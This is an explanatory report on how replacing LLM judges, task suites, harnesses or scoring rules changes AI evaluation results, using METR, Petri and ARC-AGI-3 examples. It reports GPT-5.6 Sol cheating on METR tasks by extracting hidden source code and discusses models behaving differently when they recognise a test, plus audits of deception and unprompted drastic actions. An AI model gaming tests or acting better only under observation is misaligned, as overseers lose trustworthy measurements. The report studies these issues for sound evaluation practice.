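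The new Mistral version gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific comment on each proposal, and on the anchors it listed more defects in the flawed proposals than in the clean ones, but it failed to turn that assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reduced the most common score's share of the anchors from about 90% to between 50% and 73%, depending on the sampling temperature (a setting for how random the model's output is). An operator who looked only at the average would have seen higher scores and might have concluded that the proposals had improved.

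The last column of the table shows how much of the selection would change with the judge if a company used the scores to select the best 30% of proposals. The share ranges from 37% to 59%, depending on the model. Mistral's 59% is not far from the 70% that would change if the selection were random, as expected when nearly all proposals are tied.

Some of this turnover is noise, since Qwen and Gemma replaced 11% to 29% of their own top 30% between two runs of the same version. Zhang and Yang estimate that changing the version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Adding the turnover between runs of the same version gives totals of about 38%, 52% and 34%. Only Qwen's total is close to the figure in the table, so the percentages for Gemma and Mistral are uncertain.

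They also tested whether the versions disagreed only because the newer one had more information about the topics. Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal narrowed the gap by only about 0.06 SD, and generic facts that gave no information about the proposal narrowed it at least as much. Adding context to the prompt is therefore unlikely to make a new judge agree with an old one.

The effect of replacing a judge in one domain does not predict the effect in another. When the same six judges reviewed 48 pieces of Python code, half of them with a planted bug, Qwen's shift almost disappeared. The new Mistral version was 0.79 SD more lenient than the old one, but it used the scale normally, giving its most common score only 31% of the time.

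### Why agreement with people can hide a change

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 judges from four providers on 2,377 student essays. The version comparisons use 977 Portuguese essays, written as practice for Brazil's national secondary school exam and marked from 0 to 1000. Each judge scored every essay three times. On average, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human markers and the strictest scored 189 points below them, a range of 219 points.

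The table compares two measures of agreement with the human scores. Correlation shows whether the judge gives higher scores to the essays that people scored higher. Weighted kappa also falls if the judge's scores are systematically too high or too low.

| Replacement | Shift in average score | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
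| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five shifts are far too large to be due to chance. Their direction varies even within one model family, as Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next.

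Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted that strictness would change while weighted kappa stayed flat. Kappa clearly moved in four of the five cases, which refuted the prediction. However, an operator who watched only the correlation would have seen a slight improvement when Sonnet's scores fell by 133 points. A change in kappa signals a shift but not its size or direction, so the operator should also compare average scores on the same items.

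These judges ran on Amazon's hosted service, so a shift could come from the model or from the way Amazon runs it. During the study, the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from the researcher's account before the model had scored any English essays. A company that depends on a hosted judge should have it score the anchors while the judge is still available.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found much smaller effects. They compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax, mostly as judges that choose the better of two answers. Accuracy changed significantly in only two of 18 comparisons, both of which replaced the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

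Part of the explanation may be that a judge that becomes equally strict towards both answers still picks the same winner. This makes paired comparison attractive for deciding which of two agents behaves better, though it can't show how often either one misbehaves. Each pair should go to the judge in both orders, because the latest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

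Two judges that are each right 85% of the time can still disagree on up to 30% of pairs. The lack of a significant difference in accuracy between MiniMax releases is therefore weak evidence that one can replace another without affecting a metric.

Yang and colleagues also show how the software around a judge can make its judgement appear to change. In one experiment, two judges debated before giving a verdict, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But the software counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so the researchers could not attribute the gain to the debate. A company that replaces a judge should count the unreadable outputs from both versions, because a difference in formatting alone could change the score.

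### Calibrating scores on anchors

Calibration uses anchors to convert scores from different judges to a common scale. If people have scored the anchors, the company can convert each judge's scores to the human scale. If not, it can convert the old judge's scores to the new judge's scale, which makes the series continuous but not necessarily accurate.

The simplest method corrects only the average:

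calibrated score = judge's score + (average human score − judge's average score on the anchors)

Linear calibration also corrects the spread:

calibrated score = average human score + (human SD / judge's SD) × (judge's score − judge's average score)

Sunkavalli tested both in an exploratory analysis that was not preregistered. Without calibration, the typical error in an essay's score (the root mean square error, averaged over the judges) was 191 points. Correcting the average reduced it to 167 with 10 anchors and 160 with 100, and linear calibration with 100 anchors reduced it to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse than these, at 178, because it overfitted the anchors.

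Calibration works well for averages. If Sonnet 4.5 scored a group of essays and Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays, the group's average would seem to fall by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 anchors reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average. A single calibration would usually be within 13 points of the right answer, which is precise enough for a shift of 45 points but not for one of 19.

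Detecting most shifts takes far fewer essays. Sunkavalli had both versions score the same 20 essays and tested whether the average difference was zero. This check detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Repeating the check on a schedule can also reveal changes a provider doesn't announce.

Calibration is much less effective for individual items. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still got about a quarter of the essays wrong. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the overall failure rate, which went from 55 percentage points too high to 6 points too low. An error of 6 points would be far too large for a metric that tracks how often an agent misbehaves if it does so in 0.5% of sessions.

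Zhang and Yang found the same weakness when they converted old scores to new ones. A linear conversion fitted to at least 40 proposals drawn at random from the wider pool typically removed more than three quarters of Qwen's average shift. But even a conversion fitted to the whole pool barely reduced the differences on individual proposals. The standard deviation of those differences fell from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma.

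The differences that remained after the conversion probably have different causes in the two models. When both Qwen versions scored the pool again, the new differences between their scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with the original ones, so much of what the conversion failed to correct was noise. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so the new version consistently scored particular proposals differently from the old one.

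Calibration can do harm if the anchors are poorly chosen. The old Gemma version gave every anchor a score between 6 and 8, which left too little variation to estimate the slope. The fitted formula multiplied old scores by 2.5 and subtracted 11.67, so an old score of 4 would become an impossible −1.7. Anchors need to cover the whole range of scores the judge will give in use.

### A compatibility test before the switch

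Zhang and Yang propose a test that a company can run before a new judge scores anything important. It takes about 200 calls, roughly enough for both versions of the judge to score 48 anchors twice. The company asks the questions in the order below because calibrating a judge that gives everything the same score is pointless.

| Question | Trigger | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the judge lost its resolution? | More than half of the items get the same score, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
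| Has the order changed? | The versions' rankings agree less with each other than either version's does with its own on a second run | Rescore the old items or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree on which side of the threshold more than 10% of the items fall | Calibrate on the anchors |

The resolution test needs both of its triggers. Mistral's separation of 0.24 was so close to the limit of 0.30 that it fell below the limit in only about half of the trials when the researchers resampled the anchors. The share of identical scores was a much clearer sign of poor resolution. A different prompt may restore some of the resolution, so the judge need not be withheld permanently.

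Zhang and Yang measure changes in order with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of items in the same order and 0 if they reverse as many pairs as they keep. On the pool, tau was 0.70 between two runs of the old Gemma version and 0.82 between two runs of the new version, but only 0.51 between the old and new versions. The safest remedy is to have the new judge rescore the old items.

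After fixing the thresholds, the researchers applied the test to two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the two disagreed about the threshold for 12.5% of them. DeepSeek's pro model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its flash model, with 16.7% disagreement. Neither new judge had lost resolution, so the diagnosis in both cases was that the judge needed calibration.

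They then checked the GPT result on 220 other proposals. The shift was 0.73 SD and the disagreement 33%, so the problem detected with the anchors was much larger than it had appeared. Calibration helped, but the calibrated old scores still led to a different decision on 19% of the proposals. The researchers did not run this check on the DeepSeek pair.

Zhang and Yang describe the thresholds as a proposal. They chose them by convention and wrote them down formally only after seeing much of the data. The two commercial pairs tested whether the diagnosis was right, but not whether every recommended action helps. Results close to a threshold are also fragile. A 12.5% disagreement rate on 48 anchors is six disagreements, and with two fewer the test would not have called for calibration. In such cases, Zhang and Yang advise checking a larger sample.

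A more basic problem with the order trigger is that two different models will almost always agree less with each other than each does with itself, so nearly any replacement could set it off. Qwen and the GPT pair both met this condition and should have gone to rescoring, but Zhang and Yang treated them as cases for calibration. A company could use a more practical criterion, such as how many more items cross the threshold when the version changes than when the same version runs twice.

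### Judging how agents behave

No published test seems to have had successive versions of a judge rescore the same transcripts from a broad behavioural audit. *RAudit* (2026) comes closest. It had GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.2 judge the same responses from several models whose reasoning had been criticised. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from "discerning" (a net effect of +30) under GPT-4o to "sycophantic" (−11) under GPT-5.2, while two of the other models kept their classification. The same responses can therefore support opposite conclusions about a model's behaviour, at least when the judges are several generations apart.

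Other evidence comes from replacing the judge with a different model, often from another company. Judges agree most when there is little to interpret. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded cybersecurity answers that GPT-5.4 had already graded. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 percentage points. Judging whether an agent ran a forbidden command also takes little interpretation if the transcript records every command, but judging whether it deceived the user takes much more.

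The judge matters more when it assesses longer work. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) used three judges to score agents on 1,000 tasks involving software tools. A model's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points depending on the judge, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second, third or fifth. Changing the judge can also affect some metrics more than others. When *Omni-Persona* (2026), a test of how well models personalise their answers, replaced GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, most scores fell. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.91 on one metric but only 0.66 on another.

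Large differences in behaviour usually remain when the judge changes. *TraceDance* (2026) tests agents on situations from real deployments. Its three judges all ranked the same group of behaviours highest and the same group lowest, but the two groups were about 49 to 65 percentage points apart, so only a drastic change could have reversed their order. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two judges scored almost five million responses for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and put the eight tested models in the same order. That study combines the changes each judge measured instead of the raw scores, because the judges' scales aren't directly comparable.

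Two judges can agree closely and still differ in their average scores. In *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 rated how strongly models showed unwanted behaviours such as encouraging self-harm. Their agreement reached the level conventionally called "almost perfect", yet Sonnet's average rating was 96.0 where Gemma's was 99.5, and 89.6 where Gemma's was 97.7. A developer that judged one model with Gemma and its successor with Sonnet could mistake an 8-point gap between the judges for progress.

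These swaps may exaggerate the effect of a routine update. Zhang and Yang found that changing model families was usually more disruptive than upgrading within the same family, with average shifts of up to 1.6 SD.

On the other hand, metrics that count rare behaviour are more sensitive to small shifts in the judge's scores. Suppose conduct scores follow a normal distribution and a company flags the lowest 0.5% of sessions. A judge that is 0.3 SD stricter would flag 1.1%, and one that is 0.3 SD more lenient would flag 0.2%. Real scores are often whole numbers and cluster together, so the figures would differ. Still, a shift the size of Qwen's, which is modest for an average score, could more than double the flag rate or cut it by more than half.

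The compatibility test also needs a different set of anchors for this purpose. If 99.5% of sessions are harmless, a good judge may give most of them the same high score and fail the resolution test on ordinary traffic. The anchors should therefore include many real cases of misconduct of varying severity, and harmless sessions that score close to the flagging threshold. Blatant synthetic cases alone would not show that a judge had stopped detecting subtle ones.

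Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for behavioural audits, is an example of a tool whose judges can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports January results for which Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored 362 transcripts per tested model. It cautions that the scores are mainly meaningful relative to each other. According to a third-party reference page titled *Petri*, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored Claude Mythos Preview. All three judges had changed, so a difference between Mythos Preview's score and a January score could come from the judges.

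Replacing the judge matters most when the difference between models is small. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as "a slight regression" on overall misaligned behaviour in its own automated audit, and a reader can interpret such a result only if the same judges scored both models. Rescoring an older model's Petri transcripts with the new judges would take just 1,086 calls. But the models that conduct the audit conversations also changed, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and rescoring can't correct for that.

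## Changing the test tasks, scenarios, software or scoring rules

When a company replaces only the judge, it can have the new judge rescore old transcripts. This doesn't work when the test itself changes, because new tasks or scenarios produce new transcripts. So does a new harness, which is the software that runs a model on test tasks, including its prompts, tools and memory handling. To compare results across such a change, the evaluator has to run old models on the new test or keep some old tasks in it.

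### METR's new task suite

METR changed both its tasks and its harness in January 2026 and published enough data to show the effect of each change. Its metric, the 50% time horizon, measures capability rather than misbehaviour, but a new test can distort either kind of metric in the same way.

METR gives an agent software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, each labelled with the time a skilled person needs for it. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

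success rate = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The fit estimates h, the agent's time horizon, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, roughly the fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the predicted success rate is 98% for one-minute tasks, 82% for one-hour tasks and 37% for 30-hour tasks. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

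The horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. If METR replaced some two-hour tasks with others that also take people two hours but are easier for agents, agents would succeed more often at that length and their horizons would rise.

The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or the human time of another 53. The changes and removals mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that agents could easily cheat on. Only 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, are unchanged. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own harness, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute.

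METR then measured some of the same models again. The table gives their 50% time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old version | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

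The models themselves had not changed, but the trend became steeper because horizon estimates fell for the oldest models and rose for the newer ones. The doubling time for models since 2023 went from 165 days to 131, which means that horizons grow about 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold.

The two trends use slightly different sets of models, but this probably caused little of the difference between them. A line fitted to only the seven models in the table gives a similar drop in doubling time, from about 174 days with the old values to 138 with the new ones.

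Most of that drop comes from the two versions of GPT-4. Revising only their values would reduce the doubling time from 174 days to 146, while revising only the other five would reduce it to 163. GPT-4's horizon fell by two to five minutes, but the trend uses logarithms, so halving a horizon of eight minutes affects it as much as halving one of eight hours. The newer models also matter, because the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024, a group that excludes both versions of GPT-4.

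The new doubling time lies just inside the old one's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is less reassuring than it seems. METR points out that the interval shows how much the estimate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share many tasks, so their estimates should agree more closely.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite an improvement and accepts that the quantity being estimated has changed a little. If that is right, 131 days may well be the better estimate, but the drop from 165 to 131 days is not evidence that AI progress sped up in January.

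*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the release, calls the faster estimates of AI progress the most relevant news in it, and contrasts growth of about tenfold a year with METR's old doubling time of seven months. Most of that contrast comes from comparing different periods, not from the new tasks. Tenfold growth a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 110 days, almost exactly what the old suite already gave for models since 2024, while the seven-month figure covered the whole period since 2019.

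### Separating the tasks from the harness

METR ran three models with every combination of old and new tasks and old and new harness, the same two-by-two design that separates the effect of a new monitor from the effect of a new agent. Horizons are again in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old harness | Old tasks, new harness | New tasks, old harness | New tasks, new harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
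| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Horizons are better compared as ratios than as differences, because the trend uses logarithms. For o3, the new tasks multiplied the horizon by 1.23 under the old harness and by 1.53 under the new one, a geometric mean of 1.37. The new harness multiplied it by 0.92 on average. Together, the two effects produce the overall rise of 27%.

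METR concludes that the harness explains a relatively small share of the changes. This holds for o3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed. For GPT-4o, however, changing the tasks and changing the harness each cut the horizon by about a quarter. This split is approximate because METR rounded the values for the new tasks to whole minutes and a horizon of six minutes has a wide margin of error.

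METR also compared the two harnesses on the old tasks alone, using five models and a paired test of their task scores. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, and the other three showed no significant difference. A change of harness can favour some models over others, so correcting every model's score by the same amount would be wrong.

The horizon is noisy. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of those three, it rose 34%, from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect, although the model's task scores did not differ significantly. An evaluator who wants to detect a harness effect should compare scores task by task, because fitting a curve can turn small differences in success into large differences in the horizon.

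### Models that nobody measured again

METR made new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some of the other 19 were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed large changes to the way the harness lets a model use tools. METR also skipped models that were far behind the best when they came out, since these would hardly affect a trend in the best models.

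It ran GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview on the new tasks with the old harness just before their developer withdrew them. A change of harness therefore can't explain why the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35%. Companies that track the behaviour of their own agents have an advantage because they can keep a working copy of each one.

To cover the years before 2023, METR combined the two versions, keeping the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and using the new values for all later models. The combined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the old trend.

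This shows that the long-run estimate doesn't depend much on which version of the test suite is used for the values from GPT-4 onwards. The two versions of GPT-4 lie towards the middle of the longer period, so lowering their values changes the trend's curvature more than its slope, and METR found that a straight line now fits slightly less well. But the stitched trend can't show that the two suites give similar results for the early models, because both lines use the same three values for them.

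The stitched series could also be wrong where the two versions meet. GPT-4 scored roughly half as much on the new suite as on the old one. If GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would also score half as much, the rise from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 would contain one more doubling, and the average doubling time over the whole period would be about 182 days instead of 196. Nobody can check this without running the early models on the new suite. A chart of a stitched series should therefore show which version each value comes from, as METR's does.

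### Corrections to the fitted curve

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The fit had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. When most tasks are shorter than an agent's horizon, a curve that is too shallow crosses 50% at too long a task length. The correction therefore lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

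At a doubling time of 131 days, 20% equals about six weeks of progress. The January trends included the mistake, so they probably overstated the growth slightly. Unlike the change of tasks, this correction required no new runs, because METR could refit the curves to results it already had. An evaluator who stores the outcome of every run, not just the final score, can apply a new formula to the whole series at once.

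Other choices in the fit matter more as agents approach the limit of the suite, which has no task longer than 30 hours. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to be shallow to allow for a few failures on easy tasks. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 50% horizon can therefore fall even when an agent has really improved. The 80% horizon, which is less affected by the lack of long tasks, almost doubled to more than two hours.

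Errors in the human times affect the horizon too. METR found that 80% of its estimated times are within a factor of about four of the true time. The longest times are also likely to be overestimates, because an extreme value in noisy data is often extreme partly by chance. One rough correction for this noise would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR has low confidence in the size of this effect. Revising the human times, as METR did for 26 tasks in January, can therefore change an agent's score even if the agent performs the same.

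### Three ways to count cheating

The scoring rule had its largest effect in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

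| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of 131 days, that gap equals about 20 months of progress. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement.

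Counting cheating as failure estimates what the model achieves within the rules, but it treats the model as incapable of any task on which it cheated, although it might have solved some of them honestly. Counting cheating as success estimates how often the model gets past the scoring software by any means. Dropping the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model.

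Even under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol isn't comparable with earlier models if METR detects a different share of its cheating than of theirs. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which people then review. Any cheating attempt this process misses counts as a success. If METR improved its detection and applied it only to new models, the new models' horizons would fall relative to those of older models that cheat just as often. METR also thinks the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

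Safety tests have the same problem with runs that end early. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 runs and another 200 crash. The misbehaviour rate is 5% if the evaluator counts crashes as harmless, 6.25% if the evaluator excludes them and 25% if the evaluator counts them as failures. If the crashes are unrelated to misbehaviour, a more stable harness would raise the first figure and lower the last, both towards 6.25%, without any change in the agent.

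### The suite after Time Horizon 1.1

Time Horizon 1.1 soon became too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An update based on METR's tests of public models followed on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

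According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

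These additions change the scoring as well as the tasks, because software can't score an evaluation's usefulness. In earlier work, METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole instead of using automatic checks. An average across both kinds of task would depend on the proportion of each, so a series that began with automatically scored tasks should continue with those alone.

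METR's original estimate of the doubling time, from March 2025, was about seven months, but Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time in the original plot. Secondary reports can easily attach a number to the wrong version or period, so anyone comparing horizons should check both at the source.

### More realistic scenarios in Petri

Anthropic changed the scenarios in its behavioural audit, Petri, with version 2.0 in January 2026. Each scenario begins with a seed instruction, a short brief that one model, the auditor, uses to improvise a conversation with the model under test. Anthropic wanted fewer conversations in which the tested model recognises the test, since it might behave better in them than in real use.

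Anthropic rewrote existing seeds, for example by adding concrete names and places and making opportunities for misconduct less obvious. It also added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite if one seems unrealistic. To separate the effects of the two changes, Anthropic ran ten models with each change alone and with both. The table shows how much less often Claude models stated that they were in a test.

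| Change | Median relative drop in stated test awareness |
| --- | --- |
| Rewritten seeds only | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier only | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

If the two effects were independent, the combined drop would be about 51%, so they overlap only slightly. The figures cover only awareness that models express in writing. Anthropic expects unstated awareness to fall too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

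Rates of misconduct stayed broadly similar for most models, but unprompted initiative, which means taking drastic actions that nobody asked for, fell for several models, especially with both changes together. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the planted opportunities now came later in the conversation and among mundane details, and some models missed or ignored them.

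The score therefore combines two things:

rate of unprompted initiative = share of conversations in which the model notices the opportunity × share of those in which it acts

Suppose a model used to notice 80% of the opportunities and act on 10% of those it noticed, which gives a rate of 8%. With the new scenarios, it notices only half but acts on 14% of those because it suspects a test less often. The rate falls to 7%, although the model has become 40% more likely to act when it notices an opportunity. An auditor can detect this by recording whether the model opened the relevant file or mentioned the opportunity, and reporting both the share of opportunities noticed and the share of those acted on. The second share is an imperfect measure of models' inclination to act, because models that notice subtle opportunities may differ in other ways.

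Petri 2.0 also added 70 new seeds, bringing the total to 181. Anthropic cautions that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly elicit each behaviour, a number it calls largely arbitrary. If 20 of the 111 earlier seeds give a model a reason to deceive the user, and it does so in half of those, its average deception rate is 9.0%. If the model still deceives the user in half of such seeds after the expansion, its average falls to 6.9% when five of the new seeds give it a reason to deceive, and rises to 13.8% when 30 do.

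Comparing two models on the same seeds avoids most of this problem, but the mix of seeds can still affect which model looks better. If one model mostly deceives customers in sales conversations and another mostly misreports its coding work, adding coding scenarios will make the second look worse. Reporting scores by type of scenario would reveal this.

Anthropic added new seeds in Petri 2.0 and also revised the old ones, so leaving out the new seeds doesn't make a model's score comparable with its score on the first version. The safest approach is to run an earlier model on the new version. The new model could also be run on the first version, but if it is better at recognising tests, that version's obvious scenarios could make it look safer than it is.

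### One model under two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses

A harness can change a score a lot even if the tasks stay the same. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. These are the best scores for each harness and come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both use the maximum setting (62.7% against 98.6%).

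The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what each can do with its developer's memory features. Both are sensible measures, but many readers compared Astra's 99.9% under the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% under the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits making this mistake in its own coverage. Under the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

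The older model had also gained a lot from a different harness. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. Memory settings could also affect conduct. For example, if a harness deletes the oldest messages, an agent may lose a user's early instruction not to touch a database and then delete the database, even though it is no less obedient than before.

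### Linking two tests through shared tasks

If an evaluator can't run the old model on the new test, tasks that appear in both tests can link the results. The usual method is item response theory, a family of models from educational testing that estimates how able each test taker is and how difficult each task, or item, is. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is:

probability of passing = σ(ability − difficulty)

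METR's curve has a form similar to the one used in item response theory, with the logarithm of the model's time horizon as ability and the logarithm of the time people take to complete the task as difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on those human times, while item response theory estimates it from the models' results.

In an invented example, an old agent behaves safely in 80% of 100 equally difficult test scenarios. A company then replaces 50 of the scenarios with new ones. A new agent behaves safely in 86% of the scenarios that were kept and 70% of the new ones. Its overall score is 78%, which is lower than the old agent's 80%, but the new test may be harder.

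1. Set the difficulty of the shared scenarios to 0. The old agent's ability is then log(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, and the new agent's is log(0.86/0.14), or 1.82.
2. The new agent passed 70% of the new scenarios, so its ability exceeds their difficulty by log(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. Their difficulty is therefore 0.97.
3. The old agent would have passed σ(1.39 − 0.97), or 60%, of the new scenarios, and 70% of the whole new test.

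On the new test, the new agent scores 78% and the old agent an estimated 70%, so the new agent is safer. With only 50 shared scenarios, the difference between 80% and 86% could easily be due to chance, but the example shows how to use shared scenarios to detect that a test became harder.

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, apply a fuller version of this idea to language models. They allow for several kinds of ability and let some questions distinguish between models better than others. They estimate the parameters of the first set of questions from the results of many reference models, then choose a small, varied group of questions as anchors. Each time they add a dataset, they estimate the parameters of its questions but keep those of the existing anchors fixed. This method, called fixed-parameter calibration, keeps old and new abilities on the same scale, whereas re-estimating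 everything together would shift the old values.

They tested the method on two collections of exam-style questions, with about 400 models each. With 100 anchors per dataset, it predicted a model's full score to within two or three percentage points. It also put models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.94 on one collection and 0.98 on the other. But averaging the results on 100 random questions gave correlations of 0.91 and 0.98, so the advantage was small with that many anchors. As with calibrated judge scores, errors of this size make the method unsuitable for measuring rare misbehaviour.

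The method needs many reference models. One collection required about 100, as 25 gave unstable results, but 25 were enough for the other. METR had re-estimated only 14 models, so it would have struggled to link its suites this way.

Rerunning those 14 models linked the suites through shared models instead. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) recommends linking language model tests this way because models, unlike human test takers, can all answer every question. However, developers withdraw old models, whereas an evaluator can keep old tasks indefinitely.

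### When shared tasks mislead

Every such link assumes that the shared tasks, or anchors, have kept their difficulty. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) requires this only of the anchors as a group, so a few can become easier if others become harder. The assumption fails if most anchors become easier or most become harder.

This can happen if tasks leak into training data. Suppose that the new agent in the example had trained on the 50 shared scenarios and passed 96% of them instead of 86%, but still passed 70% of the new ones. The new scenarios would then look much harder, and the old agent's estimated pass rate on them would be only 28%. The new agent's advantage on the new test would grow from 8 points to 29, although it behaves no better in scenarios it hasn't seen.

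The evaluator can check for a leak by comparing results on public and private tasks. METR did this with Time Horizon 1.1, in which 34 of the 228 tasks are public. Leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by at most 5% to 10% for most models, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the difference came from a few tasks that require an agent to optimise machine-learning code. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time at one of these tasks, at which Opus 4.5 had never succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at this kind of work. The comparison can therefore show that a score depends on a few public tasks without identifying the reason.

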